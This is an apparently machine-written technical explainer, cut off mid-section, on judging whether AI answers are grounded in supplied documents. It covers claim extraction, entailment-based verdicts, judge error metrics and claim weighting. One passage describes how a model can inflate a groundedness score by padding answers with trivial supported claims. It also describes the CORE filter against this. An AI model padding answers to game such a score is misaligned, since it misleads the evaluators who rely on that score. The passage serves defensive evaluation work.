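# Grading whether an answer is grounded in supplied documents: claim-level evidence checks and judges that rely on background knowledge

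## What it means for an answer to be grounded in supplied documents

An answer is grounded in a set of documents when those documents support every claim in it that needs support. A grounded answer can still be wrong, because the documents may contain mistakes, and claims that the documents don't support may still be true. Groundedness matters to users who need a language model to work from particular texts, for example to summarise a contract, answer questions about files retrieved by a search, or write a research report with citations.

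People can do this grading, but slowly. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues had five trained annotators rate each output. Even after practice, annotators took more than four minutes on average to rate a news summary. Developers therefore often use a judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge receives the answer and the supplied context (the only documents that count as evidence) and returns a verdict.

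*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind from Google. It has 1,719 requests for answers, summaries and rewrites, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from fields such as finance, medicine and law. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test conversations for judges, uses a short prompt for grading. The judge lists every factual claim in a response, such as a number, a name or a cause, and marks a claim as grounded only if the reference document directly supports it. Paraphrases and reasonable inferences count as supported, but invented details do not. The judge ignores greetings and hedges.

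### Groundedness and truth

For example, a judge might grade answers about the Eiffel Tower against a visitor leaflet alone. The leaflet gives the wrong opening year (1887 instead of 1889), gives the correct number of visitor levels (three), and contains nothing about the tower's name or location. The judge marks each claim as supported if the leaflet establishes it, contradicted if the leaflet establishes that it is false, and unsupported if the leaflet does not settle the matter.

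| Verdict against the leaflet | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "has three visitor levels" | "opened in 1887" |
| Unsupported | "named after Gustave Eiffel" | "stands in Berlin" |
| Contradicted | "opened in 1889" | "has five visitor levels" |

The judge should pass both claims in the top row and fail the other four. The grade doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so if the documents give a wrong date, the judge has to pass an answer that repeats it and fail one that gives the correct date.

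Researchers have several names for this distinction. In *ContextCheck*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) use "faithfulness" for consistency with a specified source and "factuality" for consistency with world knowledge. They note that checking factuality requires searching the open world for evidence, while checking faithfulness requires only the document. In an example from *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), a model given documents on Australia's population and largest cities answers that the capital is Canberra, which is true but not supported by the documents.

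*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored the same models on grounding in a document and on recall of facts from memory, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 percent on grounding and 57.1 percent on recall, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9 percent on grounding and 30.7 percent on recall. The recall questions were deliberately hard, so a model's grounding score can't be compared directly with its recall score.

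A high groundedness score therefore cannot replace a fact check, because the sources themselves may be wrong. *DREAM* (2026), a method for evaluating research reports, illustrates this with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair has a true claim and a plausible false one, both with matching citations. As the experimenters replaced more of the true claims with false ones, a score that compared claims only with their citations stayed constant, while a score that used outside evidence fell. The experiment is tiny, and its design guarantees that the citation-only score stays constant, because every claim matches its citation.

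### The "according to the source" test

Rashkin and colleagues proposed the most widely used definition of support, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if a "generic hearer" would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*, *s*". For example, suppose a leaflet wrongly says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 and doesn't mention where its name comes from. A reader who knows the tower opened in 1889 can still affirm "According to the leaflet, the tower opened in 1887", but not "According to the leaflet, the tower takes its name from Gustave Eiffel", even though the tower is named after him.

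Under the full definition, the grader first paraphrases any sentence that depends on context so that it has the same meaning outside the conversation. For example, if a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and the system replies "he was 25 years old", the paraphrase is that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. The grader then applies the "according to" test to the paraphrase. It passes if the source gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date, even though the grader has to do the subtraction. If no clear paraphrase exists, the reply fails before the grader compares it with the source.

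Under the guidelines for annotators, a response is not fully attributable if the source supports only part of it. For example, a response that dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904" is not fully attributable if the source gives only the year 1904. Annotators must also disregard whether the source is correct or trustworthy, because a separate task covers that. Rashkin and colleagues therefore call attribution a necessary but not sufficient step in ensuring quality.

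Logic offers a second way to state the test. A document *D* entails a sentence *s*, written $D \models s$, if *s* must be true whenever *D* is true. Natural language inference, the task of sorting pairs of texts by this relation, has three classes, which match the three verdicts:

- Entailment, $D \models s$, corresponds to supported.
- Contradiction, $D \models \neg s$, corresponds to contradicted.
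- Neutral, where neither holds, corresponds to unsupported.

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates entailment with the source "it is cold and wet". The source entails "it is cold", which is incomplete but grounded. It does not entail "it is cold and windy", because nothing in the source supports "windy".

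Entailment scores also match human ratings of faithfulness better than older automatic measures do. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, compared several automatic scores with human ratings of summaries of 500 BBC articles. The entailment score had a moderate rank correlation with the faithfulness ratings, 0.431, against 0.197 for the best of the word-overlap scores. Its correlation with ratings of factual correctness was weak, at 0.264.

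The definitions don't settle how much background knowledge a reader may use. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that no generic hearer exists. In their example, a golf article is about the youngest man to wear a green jacket, and the summary is about the youngest winner of the Masters Tournament. A golf fan sees that the article supports the summary, but other readers do not. Ding and colleagues label a sentence "Out-Dependent" if the document entails it only when combined with external world knowledge. They reserve "Fabricated" for sentences that don't contradict the document but don't follow from it either, even with that knowledge.

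This scheme assumes that the document and world knowledge never conflict, but the leaflet conflicts with world knowledge. If the premises give both 1887 and 1889 as the opening year, they are inconsistent, and in classical logic inconsistent premises entail every sentence, including "stands in Berlin". A judge therefore has to keep a flawed document separate from its own background knowledge (what it learned in training and can recall without the document), because it has no sound way to grade if it pools them.

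Much of the literature uses an older pair of labels, "intrinsic hallucination" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic hallucination" for output that the source neither entails nor contradicts. Neither label implies that the output is false. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) stresses that hallucinations in its sense are "not necessarily factually incorrect, only ungrounded". Judged against the leaflet, "opened in 1889" is an intrinsic hallucination and "named after Gustave Eiffel" is an extrinsic one, though both are true. The three verdicts are safer terms because usage of the older labels varies. Gogoulou and colleagues, for example, apply "intrinsic" to anything the source fails to entail.

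### Why a true but unsupported claim should fail

True but unsupported claims are common. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries and classed about 9 percent as Out-Dependent and 12 percent as Fabricated. Maynez and colleagues had earlier found, using much weaker summarizers, that over 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The two studies used different documents and counted different things, so their figures alone do not establish a trend. Still, a model with more background knowledge would probably add more correct information, and a judge with similar training would probably recognise more of it as correct.

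The first reason to fail such claims is that readers cannot trace them. A reader who checks the leaflet for the origin of the tower's name will not find it there and must trust the model, which grading against documents was supposed to make unnecessary.

Many supplied documents are also private, or newer than the judge's training data. No model can recall a company's internal price list or a policy that changed last week. A judge that accepts claims because they match what it learned in training may do little harm on questions about the Eiffel Tower, but when checking an answer against a price list it would accept last year's prices.

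The grade is also meant to measure use of the documents. Jacovi and colleagues took their documents from the internet, so some may have been in models' training data. They require a response to avoid outside knowledge "even if conflicting with the context document". If the judge gave credit for correct recall, a model that answered from memory could score as well as one that used the document.

*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) makes a formal argument using two possible worlds that have the same available evidence but differ on whether an unsupported claim is true. A rule based only on the evidence must give the same decision in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them whether it accepts or rejects the claim. Better search or a stronger model does not help, because the missing information is not in the evidence. The paper concludes that the defensible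 label is "unsupported", followed by verification, another round of retrieval, or abstention. A judge can separate the true claim from the false one only by using information from elsewhere, and then its verdict no longer describes the supplied context.

Maynez and colleagues take the opposing view that additions are acceptable if they lead to better summaries that are factual given the document and background knowledge. In one of their examples, a summary dates a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article doesn't give the year. They add that a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of annotated summaries, has a "benign" category for additions that world knowledge or common sense supports and that a reader would accept or welcome. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allows that correct additions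 could improve summaries.

Results on human writing give this view some support. When Rashkin and colleagues applied their test to human-written reference texts, only 54 percent of the news summaries and 16 percent of the replies in a set of informative conversations were fully attributable to their sources. One reference answer failed because it dated the musical *Carousel* to 1945, a year missing from the supplied passage, though few readers would object to that addition.

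But these examples concern what makes a good text, which a groundedness verdict does not have to decide. A judge can mark the 1945 date as unsupported, and the developer can then decide whether to allow it or send it to a separate fact check. Rashkin and colleagues leave that decision to whoever uses their test. Failing any unsupported claim is appropriate for answers based on private files or on medical, legal and financial documents, for cited reports, and for any request that restricts the model to the text. Allowing such claims is reasonable in summaries for a general audience and in background explanation. Rashkin and colleagues doubt that strict attribution is the right standard for casual conversation.

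### Measuring a judge's mistakes

A judge makes a false pass when it accepts an ungrounded claim or response, such as "named after Gustave Eiffel", and a false fail when it rejects a grounded one, such as "opened in 1887". Both errors can result from knowledge leakage, in which background knowledge changes a verdict that should depend only on the supplied context.

When most responses are grounded, accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can be high even if a judge passes ungrounded responses. Suppose 90 of 100 responses are grounded. Judge A passes everything, while Judge B reads the documents and makes some mistakes.

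| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| False passes (of 10 ungrounded) | 10 | 2 |
| False fails (of 90 grounded) | 0 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Macro-F1 | 47.4% | 76.5% |

Judge A has higher accuracy than Judge B but is useless. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of grounded responses that a judge passes and the share of ungrounded responses that it fails. Judge B passes 81 of 90 grounded responses (90 percent) and fails 8 of 10 ungrounded ones (80 percent), so its balanced accuracy is 85 percent. A judge that passes every response, or decides by coin toss, has an expected balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

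Macro-F1 starts from a score for each verdict. If a judge gives a verdict correctly *c* times, gives it wrongly *w* times and misses it *m* times, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + w + m}.$$

For Judge B, this is 162/(162 + 2 + 9), or 93.6 percent, for passes and 16/(16 + 9 + 2), or 59.3 percent, for fails. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores. Judge A never fails an answer, so its score for fails is zero.

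When most responses are grounded, a judge can have high accuracy and still pass nearly every ungrounded response. Jacovi and colleagues tested prompts for their judges on about 400 responses, more than four in five of them grounded. With one prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 83.7 percent accuracy but passed 98.4 percent of the ungrounded responses, and its macro-F1 was 47.0. With another prompt, its accuracy fell to 80.5 percent, but it passed only 32.3 percent of the ungrounded responses and its macro-F1 rose to 69.7. Jacovi and colleagues kept the second prompt, which made the better judge, because they selected by macro-F1 rather than accuracy.

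A weakness of macro-F1 is that it depends on the mix of grounded and ungrounded responses. If Judge B kept the same error rates on a set with 50 grounded and 50 ungrounded responses, its balanced accuracy would stay at 85 percent, but its macro-F1 would rise from 76.5 to 85.0. Macro-F1 scores are therefore not directly comparable between test sets with different shares of grounded responses.

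## Extracting the material claims from a response

Before a judge can compare an answer with the supplied context, it needs a list of the answer's material claims, the ones that convey information a reader may rely on. Mistakes in this list affect the grade, because the judge never checks a claim that is missing from the list, and if a claim is misstated, it checks something the answer didn't say.

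Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and how many levels visitors can reach. A model replies: "Happy to help! The Eiffel Tower, named after Gustave Eiffel, opened in 1887. It has three visitor levels, which makes it a wonderful day out. Visitors can therefore explore three different levels." An extractor, usually another language model or the judge itself, turns these four sentences into a list of claims in four steps.

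| Split the response | Drop what needs no support | Rewrite to stand alone | Remove duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy to help!" | dropped (greeting) | | |
| "The Eiffel Tower ... opened in 1887" | kept | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887. | kept |
| "named after Gustave Eiffel" | kept | The Eiffel Tower is named after Gustave Eiffel. | kept |
| "It has three visitor levels" | kept | The Eiffel Tower has three visitor levels. | kept |
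| "which makes it a wonderful day out" | dropped (opinion) | | |
| "Visitors can therefore explore three different levels" | kept | Visitors can explore three levels of the Eiffel Tower. | dropped (repeats the claim about levels) |

The six pieces become three claims. The leaflet supports the opening year and the number of levels, the two facts the user asked for, but contains nothing about the name, so the answer is not fully grounded.

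### From FActScore to Claimify

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023. It breaks a text into atomic facts (statements that each contain a single piece of information), checks each one against a trusted source, and reports the share that the source supports. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes FActScore's extraction method as specific to biographies. SAFE later extended the approach to other subjects by adding steps to rewrite vague references and discard irrelevant claims. Song and colleagues objected that the relevance step also discarded many claims worth checking. Their method, VeriScore (2024), extracts only verifiable claims, because evidence can't settle every atomic fact.

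Claimify, a method from Microsoft Research, deals more carefully with ambiguity. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe how it works through an answer one sentence at a time, with the question and nearby sentences as context:

1. Selection. The model discards sentences with nothing verifiable in them and trims unverifiable parts from the rest.
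2. Disambiguation. The model looks for words with an unclear referent, as in "They will update the policy next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. It resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the answer.
3. Decomposition. The model splits the clarified sentence into claims that stand alone, and puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

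Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extractors, including DnD, which splits and rewrites a sentence in a single prompt. They ran all four with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They measured whether each claim followed from the answer, and whether the claims captured each sentence's verifiable details without the unverifiable ones. For example, an extractor given "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" should keep both numbers and leave out "iconic".

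| Extractor | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details not made into claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the answer, but they left out 44 percent of the verifiable details, so a judge working from its list could not mark those details as unsupported. SAFE and DnD turned most of the unverifiable material into claims. A document is unlikely to support such claims, so a judge would fail answers for including opinions. GPT-4o did most of the scoring as well as the extraction, which weakens the comparison, but the researchers checked samples by hand and disagreed with it on whether 5 of 80 claims followed from the answer.

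If a sentence contains an ambiguity that the context can't resolve, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This rule suits fact-checking better than grading, where vague sentences would go unchecked. Under the definition of attribution by Rashkin and colleagues, the opposite happens, and a reply with no clear paraphrase fails.

Extraction is still unreliable with other models and other kinds of text. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built from peer reviews of scientific papers, used OpenAI's o4-mini to rate extracted claims. The extractors Fenice, Gemma and Qwen3-4b scored 0.31 to 0.45 out of 1 for making exactly one assertion per claim, and 0.33 to 0.52 for making claims understandable without the review. They also missed 24 to 46 percent of the claims in a reference list. Peer reviews are full of phrases like "the method" and "Figure 1", so they are probably harder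 to extract claims from than ordinary answers.

### How much one claim should contain

The simplest unit is the sentence. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prefer it in *ETRACER* because splitting sentences introduces errors and produces units that don't match how people read. But a judge can miss one unsupported detail in a sentence whose other details are supported. In the example, a judge that finds 1887 in the leaflet may pass the whole second sentence and overlook the origin of the name.

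Splitting a response into atomic facts exposes such details, but the splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence divides into one claim for each state, but an extractor could go on to "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

Splitting also loses information unless the parts are joined only by "and", because a document supports "A and B" exactly when it supports A and supports B. For example, "The tower has three visitor levels because it opened in 1887" splits into two claims that the leaflet supports. Splitting removes the unsupported "because", so the judge passes the sentence. Losing a condition can make the judge fail a grounded answer. If a document says that a tower's top level closes in high winds, an answer that repeats this is grounded, but the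 atomic fact "the top level closes" is not.

In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles is described in a sentence as supporting government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is understandable by itself, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and mark the claim false, even though his view on health care doesn't contradict the original sentence.

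A longer, self-contained claim includes the podcast and the subject. To measure how much missing context matters, Metropolitansky and Larson added as much context as possible to each claim, searched the web for evidence on both the original and expanded versions, and compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the verdicts differed for 11.5 percent of Claimify's claims and for 11.9 to 13.0 percent of the other extractors' claims. Some of these differences may have arisen because the search returned different pages for the two versions. Missing context probably matters less when the supplied material is one leaflet about one tower, and more when it is a set of search results about several people with the same name.

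Adding context to claims makes them longer and increases their overlap. *DnDScore* (2024) found that claims rewritten to stand alone were less atomic and repeated information from one another. Of the step orders compared, rewriting before splitting left the most claims after duplicates were filtered out, because the added context was worded slightly differently each time and the filter missed some of the repetition.

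No claim size is safe in every case, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. One compromise is to split a claim to find evidence, then reassemble it to judge that evidence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) rescores the evidence against the full claim and accepts a passage only if it appears word for word in the source and entails that claim.

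### When splitting makes verdicts more accurate

Hu, Long and Wang (2024) point out in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that results conflict on whether splitting claims makes verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into atomic facts, typically two to four each, and counted a claim as supported only if the document supported every fact. Splitting hardly changed GPT-4's performance, gave mixed results for specialised checkers, and made checking cost two to four times as much.

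Jacovi and colleagues compared two judge prompts, one asking for a single verdict on the whole response and one asking for a label on every sentence. The sentence-level prompt raised macro-F1 from 48.8 to 71.5 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 18 points for GPT-4o, but lowered it from 61.9 to 56.0 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That prompt also told the judge to be very strict, so the changes may not be due only to labelling each sentence. These models are now old, and newer ones may depend less on the prompt format.

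Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had annotators mark the sentences in news articles that settled each one. The language model Qwen3-14B then decided whether each rumour was true or false.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
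|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 56.4 |
| Smaller claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Smaller claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 62.7 |
| Smaller claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 54.9 |
| Smaller claims with Qwen's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 43.4 |
| Smaller claims with Qwen's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 59.6 |

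The clear gain, to 62.7, required both matched evidence and correct verdicts on the parts, and a working system starts with neither. With the model's own verdicts and unmatched evidence, splitting made results much worse. On MMM-Fact, a fact-checking dataset with several sources per claim, splitting without matched evidence or verdicts lowered macro-F1 from 75.5 to 68.8. Splitting therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the judge can find the right passage for each small claim.

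The best claim size also depends on the judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the checking models it tested did not do best on claims as small as FActScore's. It also presents a small model trained to choose how far to split.

A reasonable default for grading against documents is to treat each sentence as one claim and split it only where it joins separate assertions. The relative clause about Gustave Eiffel should become its own claim, but a condition or a "because" clause should stay in the same claim as the statement it modifies.

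### What makes a claim material

Extractors use two easily confused tests to decide which parts of a response to drop. The verifiability test removes anything that evidence couldn't settle, such as greetings and questions, and the materiality test removes anything that doesn't matter to the reader. "A wonderful day out" fails the verifiability test. If the answer had called the tower the most visited monument in France, the extractor should have kept the phrase, because evidence could settle it.

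The verifiability test removes more from some answers than from others. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) sorts claims into factual claims, opinions, non-claims and others, and 661 of its 678 claims were factual. In the Copilot answers that Metropolitansky and Larson used, annotators found a factual claim in only 63 percent of sentences. The annotators didn't always agree on which sentences contained one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, after discussing their disagreements.

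Researchers also disagree about whether opinions need support. Jacovi and colleagues' prompt exempts opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers, and their rule fails a response for a single ungrounded claim only if that claim "bears information". Yin and colleagues treat an unsupported value judgement, such as "This decision was a wise and fair move", as a type of hallucination. Their rule makes sense for summaries, because a reader would take the praise to be the document's own view, while the exemption makes sense when a user asks for advice and would take the opinion to be the model's.

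The developer should decide what counts as material and write the definition into the rubric (the judge's written instructions). Otherwise, the choice is left to the extractor in each case. When it is unclear whether a claim is material, keeping it is safer. If the judge wrongly fails the claim, a person can see the verdict and overturn it, but a dropped claim doesn't appear in the results.

### Claims whose subject is "it"

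Many sentences can't be fully understood without the ones before them. In an example from Yin and colleagues, an answer introduces two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, recommends "the former" for photography, and adds "Its body is made of titanium". The product specifications list a titanium body for the Stellar Pro and aluminium for the Orbit Lite, so the claim is supported only if "its" refers to the Stellar Pro.

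When a sentence depends on earlier ones, the usual solution is to rewrite it before judging it. Yin and colleagues' ContextCheck instead gives the judge the document, the target sentence and all the sentences before it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 96,000 examples, of which 6,000 came from summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, where speakers change often and pronouns are common. For the test sets, they had GPT-4.1 pick out sentences that depend on earlier ones from summaries of other interviews and meetings, and kept those that four language models labeled the same way. The majority label from three human annotators matched the models' label on 118 of the 120 sentences checked.

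Each judge graded both the original sentences and versions that GPT-5 had rewritten to stand alone. The table gives macro-F1. MiniCheck-7B processes each sentence in isolation, while HallOumi-8B processes the whole answer at once.

| Judge | Interviews, original | Interviews, rewritten | Meetings, original | Meetings, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 81.8 | 82.2 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| HallOumi-8B | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 79.8 |
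| ContextCheck | 92.5 | 93.4 | 95.0 | 93.5 |

Yin and colleagues report their main results with a stricter score that counts a verdict as correct only if the judge is right on both versions. ContextCheck scored 91.4 on interviews and 92.2 on meetings, compared with 80.1 and 79.7 for HallOumi-8B, the best of the other small models. ContextCheck took 317 seconds to check 623 sentences, slightly less than a pipeline that first resolved pronouns with a separate tool. Rewriting with a language model would have doubled the number of model calls.

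These results show that a judge can do without rewriting, but resolving references explains only part of ContextCheck's lead. GPT-5's rewriting raised MiniCheck-7B's score by only 0.4 points on interviews and 2.8 on meetings, so unclear pronouns were probably not its main obstacle. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ContextCheck without the earlier sentences, its strict score on meetings fell from 92.2 to 88.6, which was still well ahead of the other small models. Much of the remaining lead probably comes from training on the same kind of summaries as the test. The document may also often make the referent easy to guess, as the leaflet does for "It has three visitor levels".

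### Padding an answer with trivial claims

Many systems report the share of claims that the evidence supports, and a model can raise that share by adding trivial claims that don't improve the answer. Two of the three claims in the answer about the tower are supported, so it scores 67 percent. Suppose the model adds seven claims that follow from the leaflet, such as that the tower has visitor levels, that it has more than one, that it opened in the 1880s, and that it opened before 1900. The score rises to 90 percent, although the claim about the name is still unsupported.

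*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that padding an answer with obvious or repeated claims can inflate its FActScore. Repeating "Biden is a human" ten times can earn a perfect score, and models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text scored over 80 percent while conveying almost nothing. Padding doesn't help if a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

Their remedy, also called CORE, selects a subset of the extracted claims before the judge sees them. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the filter keeps claim *i* and 0 if it drops it, and let $w_i$ be the claim's weight. CORE chooses the values that

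$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ entails claim } j.$$

The constraint means that CORE never keeps two claims if one follows from the other. A further constraint requires that at least a set share of the kept claims follow from the original text. The weight measures how surprising a claim is, given a list *H* of statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X exists":

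$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \, -\log p(c \mid h).$$

A claim that is certain once X is known to be a person has a weight of zero. One with a probability of 1 in 100 has a weight of 4.6, using natural logarithms. Weights also determine which version of a claim CORE keeps. "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot", and with equal weights CORE might keep either one. When claims are weighted by surprise, it keeps the detailed version, which is also the one a groundedness check needs. In the padded answer, it would keep "opened in 1887" and drop "opened in the 1880s".

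Ordinary answers contain much less padding. When *DnDScore* applied CORE's filter to its extracted claims, FActScores changed by no more than two percent for most extraction methods and by almost four percent for one. Filtering matters most when developers use the score to train or rank models, because this rewards padding.

### Weighting claims by importance

Even without padding, a plain average hides serious errors in long answers. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) took model-written answers to 6,733 queries and used GPT-4o to falsify the most important fact in each. In one answer, Geronimo became a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. For questions with a single correct answer, the average FActScore fell only from 82.6 to 76.6 percent, because the key fact was one of about 22 claims.

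VITAL has a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether the claim is correct. The share of vital claims that the evidence supported fell from 72.8 to 48.7 percent when the answer's key fact was falsified. A stricter version, which flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support, flagged 89.5 percent of the falsified answers but also 45.0 percent of the unaltered ones, so it can't serve as a pass-or-fail test without a better judge or better evidence. It did worse on open-ended requests such as biographies, where it is unclear which facts are vital.

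Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use numerical weights. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (*r*) and for how central it is to the topic (*s*), and the weight is

$$\text{imp} = \alpha \, \frac{r - 1}{4} + \beta \, \frac{s - 1}{4},$$

where the developer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They apply the weights to facts that an answer ought to include, as a measure of completeness, but the same formula could weight a groundedness score. Suppose the user asks only when the tower opened, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. The opening year, rated 5 and 5, has a weight of 1. The number of levels, rated 1 for relevance and 3 for centrality, has a weight of 0.25. An answer that gives 1889 and three levels has one supported claim out of two, or 50 percent, but its weighted score is 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent.

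*MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives a fact more weight if more of them mention it. This method suits general knowledge but not grading against documents, because the models receive only the question. Facts found only in a private file would get little or no weight, however much they matter to the user.

Wanner and colleagues do not specify where the weights should come from, but suggest that the answer depends on users' preferences and the type of question. Weighting also calls for caution when grading groundedness, because an unsupported detail with a low weight reduces the score only slightly, and the model that assigns the weights may rate a wrong dose or date as peripheral.

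### Background knowledge in the rewritten claim

An extractor that rewrites claims can use its background knowledge to add or change facts. The grade can then be wrong even if the judge compares the extracted claims with the documents perfectly.

| In the answer | On the extractor's list | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| "opened in 1887" | "opened in 1889" | The leaflet contradicts the corrected year, so a grounded claim fails. |
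| "It has three visitor levels" | "The Eiffel Tower in Paris has three visitor levels" | The leaflet doesn't mention Paris, so a grounded claim fails. |
| "has five visitor levels" | "has three visitor levels" | The leaflet supports the corrected number, so an ungrounded claim passes. |

In the first and third cases the extractor corrects an apparent error. In the second it fills a gap, which is harder to avoid because the rewriting step is meant to add context. Metropolitansky and Larson criticise an earlier rewriting method, Molecular Facts, because it makes the model choose one person when a name could refer to several, and the model relies on what it learned in training instead of on the sentence and its context.

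Claimify expands a partial name or an abbreviation only if the full form appears in the question or the nearby text, and it puts inferred words in brackets. A judge could then treat "[in Paris]" as the extractor's addition and not penalize the answer for it.

Comparing each claim with the original sentence should catch a changed year or number, since "opened in 1889" doesn't follow from "opened in 1887". In Metropolitansky and Larson's test of this kind, 10.9 percent of DnD's claims didn't follow from the answer, compared with 1.0 percent of Claimify's. Those figures cover every kind of misstatement, so they don't show how many misstatements came from background knowledge. They may also leave out additions like "in Paris", because the model doing the comparison has background knowledge of the tower's location and may accept the longer claim as equivalent.

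Reading each sentence in place, as ContextCheck does, avoids rewriting claims but makes mistakes harder to trace. The version that scores best on sentences that depend on earlier ones outputs only a label, with no record of how it resolved pronouns such as "it". A second version writes out its interpretation before the verdict, but its strict score on the interview summaries was 88.0, compared with 91.4 for the label-only version.

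## Finding the supporting passage and deciding whether it is enough

For each claim, the judge has to find the relevant passages in the supplied context and then decide whether they establish the claim. *InFi-Check* (2026) separates these steps when it builds training data for fact-checkers. Language models pick out the sentences that ground each claim, and three models then vote on whether those sentences are enough. Many judges do both steps in one prompt, which makes it harder to tell whether a wrong verdict came from a missed passage or a misread one.

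How much the judge must read depends on the verdict. It can pass "has three visitor levels" after finding the line of the leaflet that gives the number, but it must check the whole leaflet before marking "named after Gustave Eiffel" as unsupported, because the last page might explain the name. A poor search therefore mostly causes the judge to fail claims that the leaflet supports. It can also cause the judge to pass a false claim if it stops at the first match and misses a later correction.

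### Locating candidate passages

The methods that need the least computation compare sentences by similarity. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) tested several on 1,558 answers to legal research questions, some of which GPT-4o had altered slightly so that they no longer matched their sources. One method converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the context sentence closest to each answer sentence. Another looks for shared strings of 21 characters. A third uses a model trained to recognise factual consistency to score every context sentence against the answer sentence, and keeps the highest score. The paper also tested prompting large models, and the best method overall reached a macro-F1 of about 80.

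Alternatively, the judge can read the entire context for every claim, which avoids missed passages but takes more computation. *MiniCheck* gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, which split into 26 to 41 atomic facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

Long documents appear to make the task harder. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports results by document length on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for checking single claims against a document. Its system, which the authors' company sells, splits a claim into parts and asks two or three other models questions about them. On documents under 200 words, the system reached 81.0 percent balanced accuracy, and one of its component models reached 80.2 percent alone. On documents of 800 words or more, the scores were 77.4 and 74.7 percent. The length groups contain different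 mixes of datasets, so length may not explain the whole drop. Contracts and research reports are often far longer than 800 words.

### Support spread over several passages

*MiniCheck* compares a claim *c* with each document $D_1, D_2, \dots$ separately and counts it as supported if at least one document supports it:

$$\text{supported}(c) = \max_j M(D_j, c),$$

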